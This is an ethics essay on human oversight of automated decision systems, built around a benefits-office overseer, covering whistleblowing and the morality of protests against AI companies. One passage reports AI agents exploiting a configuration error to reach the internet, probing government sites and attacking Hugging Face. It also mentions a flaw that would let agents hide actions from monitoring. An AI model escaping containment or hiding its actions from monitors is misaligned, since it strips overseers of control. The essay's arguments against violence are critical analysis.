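Even an overseer with the power to intervene may not notice when she should. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws. Most research suggested that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Because the policies are written as if people can, governments can more easily adopt bad algorithms and blame junior staff when something goes wrong.

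Some of Green's evidence comes from police work. London officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

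Agencies usually buy an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. In the studies he reviews, explanations of the algorithm's output didn't solve this problem, and some made people trust bad advice more.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use an algorithm that scores the risk to each child. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the mistaken scores. The staff were experienced, were doing their normal work and had other information about the families, so they were closer to Lena than laboratory volunteers are.

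Green's evidence ends in about 2021, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Newer experiments still find that people often accept wrong advice from an AI, and that many of their overrides are mistakes. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. So we can't say with much confidence how many of the system's mistakes someone like Lena would catch.

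Lena's office could test how many wrong decisions she catches. Suppose it slips 40 decisions that it knows to be wrong into her queue over a month, and she catches 10. If the 400 stopped payments are all mistakes of the same kind, we would expect her to catch about 100 and miss about 300. Managers who know this can't honestly tell the households that her oversight protects them. If they have never run such a test, they don't know whether it does.

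### A duty to supply the power or switch the system off

If Lena can't correct the system's mistakes, somebody else may have a duty to make correction possible. The argument is roughly this.

1. An office may run a system that can wrongly take away people's rent money only if someone can correct its mistakes before they do serious harm.
2. In Lena's office, nobody can.
3. So the office must give someone that power, or stop letting the system cut off payments.

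The principle that "ought" implies "can" does not excuse the managers, because they can do either of these things. The argument may also apply to the supplier, if it sold the office a system whose decisions nobody could reverse in time.

The first step is the most open to question, since people run plenty of machines without an overseer and the caseworkers made mistakes too. But it requires only that someone can correct the system's mistakes, even if the system makes fewer than people did. Suppose the caseworkers wrongly stopped 600 payments and the system wrongly stops only 400. That is a good reason to keep the system, but not to leave the 400 households without help if the office could help them and still keep it.

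A stronger objection is that Lena may use the power badly. If the system is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, most of her overrides could be mistakes. Sterz and colleagues would say that she has causal power without enough epistemic access. The office could give her a smaller power, such as keeping a payment going for two weeks while someone examines the file. If the average payment is £800 a month, paying all 400 households for an extra two weeks would cost about £160,000. Some of that might be lost to fraudsters, but a family that loses its home won't get it back by winning an appeal three months later.

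Green worries instead that better oversight might make a bad system look acceptable. If the rule that takes away a month's rent money over a late report is unjust, it remains unjust even when an overseer applies it perfectly. He therefore wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before they start. He thinks an agency should stop using a bad algorithm that can't be made good enough.

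This seems right, but it matters how the managers stop the system. It also pays 9,000 households correctly, and if the managers shut it down entirely, those households might lose their money too. They would do better to suspend only the system's power to stop payments, or to have caseworkers ready to take over.

### A company that could stop

Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), placed the decision hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI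 resumed training on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That would put the start at about 20 September, before the disclosure, which fits The Straits Times' account better.

Lena can report an unsafe system but can't stop it, whereas OpenAI could stop its own and so couldn't plead inability. It could plead expense, and it says that its higher security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost can count against a duty to stop, but it doesn't remove the duty as inability does. Stopping was also an easier choice for OpenAI than it would be for a benefits office, because nobody relies on a training run to pay their rent.

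OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before resuming. It had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

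So a company can have the power to stop while the people who check its work do not. If an evaluator thinks training has resumed too early, she can say so, but the company can carry on, which puts her in much the same position as Lena.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep some way of shutting down, slowing or suspending their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This would prevent a company from giving up its ability to stop a model and then using that inability as an excuse. Who would decide when to use these controls is a separate question.

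### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has written part of this argument into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision and stop the system safely.

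Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use of the system. If Lena's office were in the EU, the office would have this duty to suspend. Neither article requires an overseer who lacks the authority to stop a system to stop it anyway.

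Three of the four conditions appear in these rules in some form, but the fourth, the overseer's intentions, hardly appears. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for being vague. Its list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an office could argue that its overseer doesn't need every ability on it. Courts and technical standards will have to settle how much she needs. The list mentions the system's output but not its input, which in Lena's office is the misread payslips.

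These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as deciding on benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Until December 2027, an office could appoint a powerless overseer without breaching either article, though the moral argument for giving her some power doesn't depend on the date.

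### When an overseer should blow the whistle

Suppose Lena has reported the 400 stopped payments to her manager, the director and the ministry, and has asked for the power to delay them. All three have thanked her, and the minister still tells the public that a trained overseer checks the system. Does she have a duty to tell someone outside?

Richard De George, a philosopher of business ethics, proposed the best-known criteria for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. An employee may blow the whistle if her organisation is seriously harming the public and she has told her immediate superior and tried every other channel inside the organisation. She has a duty to do so if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes.

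Lena seems to meet the first three conditions, though she can't be expected to spend six months on internal channels if the rent is due on Friday. Her records may well meet the fourth. De George's last condition resembles the success condition for self-defence, and it is the hardest for a powerless person to meet. If nobody outside would get the payments restored, De George would say Lena may speak out but doesn't have to.

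Michael Davis, in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), thinks this account misses what usually troubles whistleblowers, which is their own part in the wrong. He thinks a person must reveal what she has learned through work she does voluntarily if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. He doesn't require her to have any chance of preventing the harm.

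Davis's account fits an overseer especially well. An ordinary caseworker contributes by signing letters. Lena may no longer sign any, but she still contributes because the minister uses her post to reassure people who might otherwise ask questions. He can no longer do that if she says publicly that she can't stop or correct anything. So even on De George's account, she may have good reason to expect one necessary change, because even if the payments don't resume, the public will know that nobody is effectively overseeing the system. De George is still right that she needs good evidence and should normally try internal channels first, since she may be wrong about the 400 claims. She can be much surer of her own lack of power, and she can reveal it without disclosing any claimant's file.

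Lena's legal protection depends on where she works and what she reports. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most advanced models. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Lena doesn't work for one of these companies, and 400 stopped payments are far below that threshold.

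California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, would be more useful to her. It protects public and private employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

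The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They can report inside the organisation or directly to an authority. If they go public, the Directive generally protects them only if the authority has failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if they have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger or that reporting to an authority would be useless or lead to retaliation. Since August 2026 the Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. But the duties in Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to benefits systems until December 2027, so for now an overseer who cannot stop such a system has no breach of those duties to report. The Directive also covers data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so she might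 have a better case there.

All of these laws mainly cover breaches of the law or dangers to the public. None of them clearly protects Lena if her complaint is that the system applies a lawful rule that is cruel to people who report their earnings a week late.

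## How much a person must risk, and what she may not do to others

If Lena tells a newspaper about a cruel but lawful rule, she may lose her job, and she may not be able to get it back under whistleblowing laws. Whether she still has a duty to speak depends partly on how much a person must risk to help others.

### How demanding is the duty to help?

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, if he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. If he is right, most people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do, perhaps until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped anyone else. He also offers a weaker version,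 which lets us stop when giving more would mean sacrificing something morally significant.

Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that a person may give her own interests more weight than a stranger's, because how much she cares about her own life doesn't depend on how much it matters to the world as a whole.

Neither philosopher uses a formula, but a simple one shows how they differ. Let p be the chance that an act succeeds, B the benefit if it does, C the cost to the person who acts, and M the extra weight she may give to her own interests. She has a duty to help if

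p × B > M × C.

For Singer, M is 1. Scheffler gives no figure, so we assume M is 20. On either view, the duty is weaker the more a person stands to lose or the less likely she is to succeed.

One unit is the harm a household suffers when it loses a month's payment, and we assume that losing her job would be ten times as bad for Lena. The figures for the ombudsman and the two kinds of refusal come from earlier examples, and the rest are made up.

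| What Lena could do | Expected benefit | Expected cost to her | Duty if M = 1? | Duty if M = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone 50 households | 10 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the ombudsman | 20 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse secretly, with a one in five chance of dismissal | 27 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Refuse openly, with an even chance of dismissal | 140 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Resign in public, with a one in 100 chance of restoring the payments | 4 | 10 | No | No |

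Even Singer's principle doesn't require Lena to resign here, because she would lose more than she could expect the households to gain. On Scheffler's view she has to refuse openly but not secretly, because an open refusal, though more dangerous, may persuade her colleagues to join her.

In the table, refusal counts only as a way of helping. But if Lena signs, she also contributes to the wrong, and most people think we must give up more to avoid harming someone than to stop others from harming them. A man may be entitled to keep his job even if giving it up is the only way to save a stranger, but he may not push a stranger into a pond to keep it. So Lena may have to refuse secretly even if M is 20. There is still a limit to what she must risk, since the grocer whom the mobsters threatened seemed entitled to fire his mediocre employee.

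Liam Murphy has a different objection to Singer. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their share. If 60 caseworkers divided 400 households between them, each would make about seven calls. On this view, Lena could stop after seven, even if her colleagues made none and she had time for 50. That seems heartless. If two children are drowning and the only other passer-by walks off, we would expect you to pull out both. Murphy's view is more persuasive about large sacrifices, because it seems unfair for Lena to lose her career over a wrong that 59 other people are helping to commit.

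Lena's colleagues could make the burden fairer by sharing the cost. If all 60 caseworkers agreed to cover the lost pay of the first person dismissed, each would lose only about a sixtieth of it. A refusal that was too much to ask of Lena might then become a duty. Her colleagues may therefore owe her some money even if they are too frightened to join her in refusing.

### May she resist, or must she?

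Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, goes further than most in what he thinks people may do. In *When All Else Fails* (2018), he argues that government officials have no special immunity from people who defend themselves or others. We may deceive officials, sabotage their work or even use force against them if we could do the same to a private person committing the same injustice. Most of the book defends this permission, and Brennan leaves the question of duty to a closing chapter, *Must You Resist?*

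It makes sense to separate what a person may risk from what she must risk. A passer-by may fight off a mugger to protect a stranger, but few people would say she must if the mugger has a knife. She probably has to call the police once she is safe. If officials are morally on a par with private wrongdoers, the same should hold for someone who sees an official commit an injustice. Lena is allowed to take some serious risks for the households and required to take some small ones.

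Under Brennan's comparison, she doesn't have to do more just because the wrongdoer is an institution or is powerful. If anything, she may have to do less, since it is harder to justify requiring a risky act when it is likely to fail. But she may have to do more because she is an overseer. Similarly, a lifeguard must swim out in rougher water than other bathers must, but not when she would certainly drown.

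### The hunger strikes outside Anthropic

Some people have risked much more than Lena in protests against AI companies. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could threaten human existence, and call for an end to its development. After 30 days Amodei had not responded, and Reichstadter stopped because his health was failing.

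Two other men began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's London offices that month. One, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, soon stopped on the advice of two doctors, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported.

The strikes did not achieve their main aim. Reichstadter's strike got a fair amount of press coverage, but Morgan (2026) reports that neither company responded, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that it failed to pause Anthropic's work. The strikes may have helped the protesters find allies. Trazzi later organised a march of nearly 200 people in March 2026 and led one of about 400 in July. Some marchers may have heard of him because of his strike, but plenty of people were worried about AI by then for other reasons.

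Trazzi had asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did too. The following January, when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about a collective pause, he answered "I think so", according to the Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). This is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but it came four months later, and Hassabis could have said the same without the hunger strike. None of the companies has directly answered the marchers' demands.

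In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was protesting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes his view that a long strike would be bad press for the company. That gives him a more definite idea of how he might succeed than hoping that Amodei will change his mind. But the plan works only if the public blames Anthropic, and people may instead blame Callender or not hear about him.

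Callender named eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). Anthropic could meet one by putting a warning on its products that AI might kill everyone, a risk it had already described to investors. He would also stop if his health passed limits he had set, or if he decided his time would be better spent elsewhere. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reported that Callender was in the tenth day of his strike on 2 December, so by then he had not accepted any of the conditions as met.

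Singer's principle might seem to require a person to risk her life on a hunger strike if the stakes are large enough. A strike with a one in a billion chance of saving all 8 billion people alive would save an expected eight lives. By the same reasoning, she would have to risk her life for almost any cause that might prevent human extinction, however slim the chance.

But nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one in a billion chance of helping from an equal chance of doing harm. Singer's principle also requires a person to compare a hunger strike with everything else she could do. If she stays healthy, she can write, organise and protest for decades. If she could do about as much good that way, even Singer's principle would not require her to risk her life. Callender allows for this, since he says he will stop if he finds a better use for his time.

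A duty is even harder to find here on views that let people give their own lives extra weight. Nobody could reasonably say Trazzi failed in a duty by listening to his doctors. A hunger strike also harms people who never agreed to it, including the striker's family and anyone who copies it. So even friends who think a striker is right about AI have good reason to help him stop.

### Blocking OpenAI's door

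Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, took a smaller risk but also got in other people's way. On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, the jury heard that police told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on from the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

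A jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The judge then dismissed the first charge on free speech grounds, according to her lawyer, quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also owed fines and fees, which she could pay off with 128 hours of community service. Her jail term began on 14 August 2026.

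Kaufmyn's defence was necessity. In California, this defence requires a defendant to show, roughly, that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, that she had no adequate legal alternative, that she didn't create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, testified about the dangers of advanced AI. Kaufmyn's lawyer had also subpoenaed Sam Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena months before the trial.

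The jury rejected the defence, according to David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so we don't know whether this one doubted the danger or only doubted that blocking a door would reduce it. Protesters usually have difficulty overcoming the second doubt. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a necessity defence from people who had disrupted a tax office to oppose American spending in El Salvador. The court reasoned partly that such a protest is unlikely to prevent the harm by itself, because the government would still have to change its policy. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but the same reasoning could apply here, because OpenAI would also have had to choose to stop.

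Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office's statement doesn't mention any injuries, but a chained door could trap people in a fire, and the police had offered the protesters another place to stand. Kaufmyn could have stood on the sidewalk and told people what she thought of OpenAI. But she said she wanted to sound the alarm, and hardly anyone would have reported on a few people with placards.

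The blockade attracted little attention at first. When the trial began, only Gazetteer SF attended the press conference. The jail term interested far more people, and Democracy Now! broadcast Kaufmyn speaking from the county jail. Kaufmyn thinks prominent people's growing concern shows her warnings are getting through. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a month before she went to jail, a more obvious reason for their concern. There is no good evidence that OpenAI changed anything because of the blockade.

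Stop AI kept protesting, however. In November 2026 its members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance, and police arrested and cited four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter told the crowd that the sit-in was a first step towards mass action. If he is right, each blockade is worth more than what it achieves by itself. But most such first steps don't lead to a mass movement, so any estimate of the sit-in's value should include the chance that it won't either.

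Anyone who blocks a door now may also find it harder to argue that she had no legal alternative, because in November 2026 four organisations asked a San Francisco court for an order against five AI companies (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Kaufmyn could not have relied on that lawsuit in February 2025. It may fail or take years, but a protester now would have to explain why she couldn't wait for it or support something similar.

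### Is there a responsibility to disrupt?

In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Holdo (2026) thinks Kaufmyn's case is about citizens' responsibilities as well as their rights. He asks whether citizens should stay docile and cooperative or do what they can to disrupt what the companies are doing, and he favours disruption. He draws on Clarissa Hayward's argument that disruptive protests make people face injustices they would prefer not to know about. He also thinks AI is reorganising daily life in ways that make it harder to question, so disruption is needed before everyone gets used to it.

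Hayward's argument seems right about some protests. People who ignore leaflets may ask what a protest is about if it keeps them out of their office. But they may ask only when the police will clear the door. The jurors in Kaufmyn's trial heard an expert explain the dangers and still convicted her, though they could have believed the expert and still thought she had broken the law.

Even if a democracy needs disruptive protests, it doesn't follow that every citizen must take part in one. A town needs firefighters, but most residents have no duty to join the fire service. They do have to pay for it and move their cars out of its way. Similarly, Lena might do her share by helping with a dismissed colleague's rent or giving evidence for someone on trial. Holdo gives her a good reason not to stay docile, but she still has to decide how to act and how much to risk.

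Disrupting a company is also different from disrupting the people who depend on it. If Lena chained the door of the benefits office, claimants who had come to appeal could not get in. Blockading a software company's offices is easier to justify because it causes less hardship to outsiders, though the staff still have some claim to come and go.

### Turning on the people behind the AI

An objector can't harm the AI, but she could hurt the people who built it, sold it or decided to use it. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI as a threat to human existence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that someone who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone might see such an attack as the lesser evil. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, condemned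 the attack and all other violence.

Defensive violence must meet the necessity condition, which Fran's act failed. Philosophers usually add that the violence must be proportionate to the harm it prevents, and that the person it harms must be liable, meaning that she is responsible for an unjust threat in a way that makes her a fair target. If an attacker cannot stop an AI, attacking the people behind it fails these conditions.

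Most people near an AI company are not responsible for any threat. A receptionist, a cleaner or an executive's child is no more liable than a passer-by. Others have some responsibility. Lena's manager chose the software, and an engineer may have ignored warnings about irregular earnings. They may owe the households an apology, compensation and a lot of work to put things right, and perhaps they should lose their jobs. But injuring them over stopped payments would be grossly disproportionate, even if it somehow restarted the payments.

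If Lena hurt her manager, someone else would take over his job and the software would process the next day's claims as usual. Being unable to reach a wrongdoer doesn't make it permissible to hurt someone else. She can also try less harmful options, such as an appeal, a joint refusal or a court case. Even if they all fail, violence isn't necessary, because it won't avert the harm.

An attack on an engineer is harder to justify as a futile protest than Fran's breaking Eric's wrist. Fran was resisting a man while he was raping her, and there was no doubt about what he was doing or that he was to blame. An engineer at her desk is not attacking anyone in that way. The objector can also protest in words, and probably adequately. If he says he is acting for humanity, he is protesting on behalf of billions of people who never asked him to hurt anyone and would mostly be appalled.

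The strongest argument for violence rests on what may be at stake. Krueger, who called for non-violent action, has said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If a man really held a gun to your head, a bystander could use force to stop him. If an AI company might cause everyone's death, the argument goes, an attack that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, while injuring or killing one person who was partly responsible.

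This argument makes no mistake about the value of human life, and it needs a better reply than that violence is illegal. It goes wrong in relying on a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, because an attack might also make extinction more likely. It might make people sympathise with the company, discredit its critics, put a less cautious person in charge or make governments treat all protesters as dangerous. If an attack had a one in a million chance of preventing extinction and a 1.1 in a million chance of causing it, the expected result would be a net loss of 800 lives, in addition to the victim's. The stakes are as large if the attack backfires as if it succeeds, and nobody can estimate such chances to within one in ten million.

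The unilateralist's curse is another reason for caution, since whoever turns to violence will probably be unusually sure of the danger and of his own ability to end it. An enthusiast who thinks AI will soon cure every major disease could use a similar calculation to justify attacking protesters who delay it. We should be very wary of a method that can justify violence by either of them.

Most people who aren't pacifists would agree that you may knock a man down if he is about to press a button that will certainly kill millions and there is no other way to stop him. But then you can prevent the harm, so you aren't an objector in the sense used here. You are also certain what he will do, you have no time to call anyone, and a single act ends the threat, none of which is true in the real cases. An executive asleep at home is not in that position, and an AI company has many employees and competitors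 who would carry on without him.

Threats fail for the same reasons. If Lena told her manager that something might happen to his family, she would terrorise people who have done nothing wrong, give him good reason to call the police, and make it easier for him to dismiss everything the staff had said about the 400 households.

### Damage and interference

Damaging things is easier to justify than hurting people. If you break a neighbour's window to get a child out of a burning house, you have done nothing wrong, although you may owe him for the glass. The damage prevents something much worse, is limited to the window, and can be repaired. The same reasoning doesn't justify smashing a terminal in the benefits office, because that wouldn't restore anyone's payments.

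Brennan would say that government property has no special protection, so Lena may damage it if she may damage a private wrongdoer's property in the same circumstances. That doesn't help her much, because she may not smash a private landlord's computer either if doing so has no effect on his tenants. The 1811 machine-breakers had a better argument, since the machines they broke could no longer do the work, though the owners could buy others. An objector can, by definition, damage only what surrounds the AI, such as offices and equipment that people also use for other things.

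Interfering with a system may be worse than breaking a terminal because it is hard to know who relies on the system. Suppose someone disrupted the computers in Lena's office and delayed the 9,000 correct payments by a week. If only 5% of the households had no savings, 450 might go without food, which is more than the 400 households Lena was trying to help. Those 400 would still not have their money, because the office would restore the system with the same rules.

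A larger system usually has more people who depend on it, and an outsider usually can't identify them. A company may use the same equipment to run a chatbot, schedule hospital appointments and answer calls from people in distress. Someone who interferes with the equipment may be unable to undo what she has done once she learns who depends on it. If she works in secret, nobody can warn her beforehand or ask her afterwards what she changed.

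An important difference between sabotage and refusal is that if Lena openly stops signing letters, her managers know exactly what she has stopped doing and can get the correct payments out another way.
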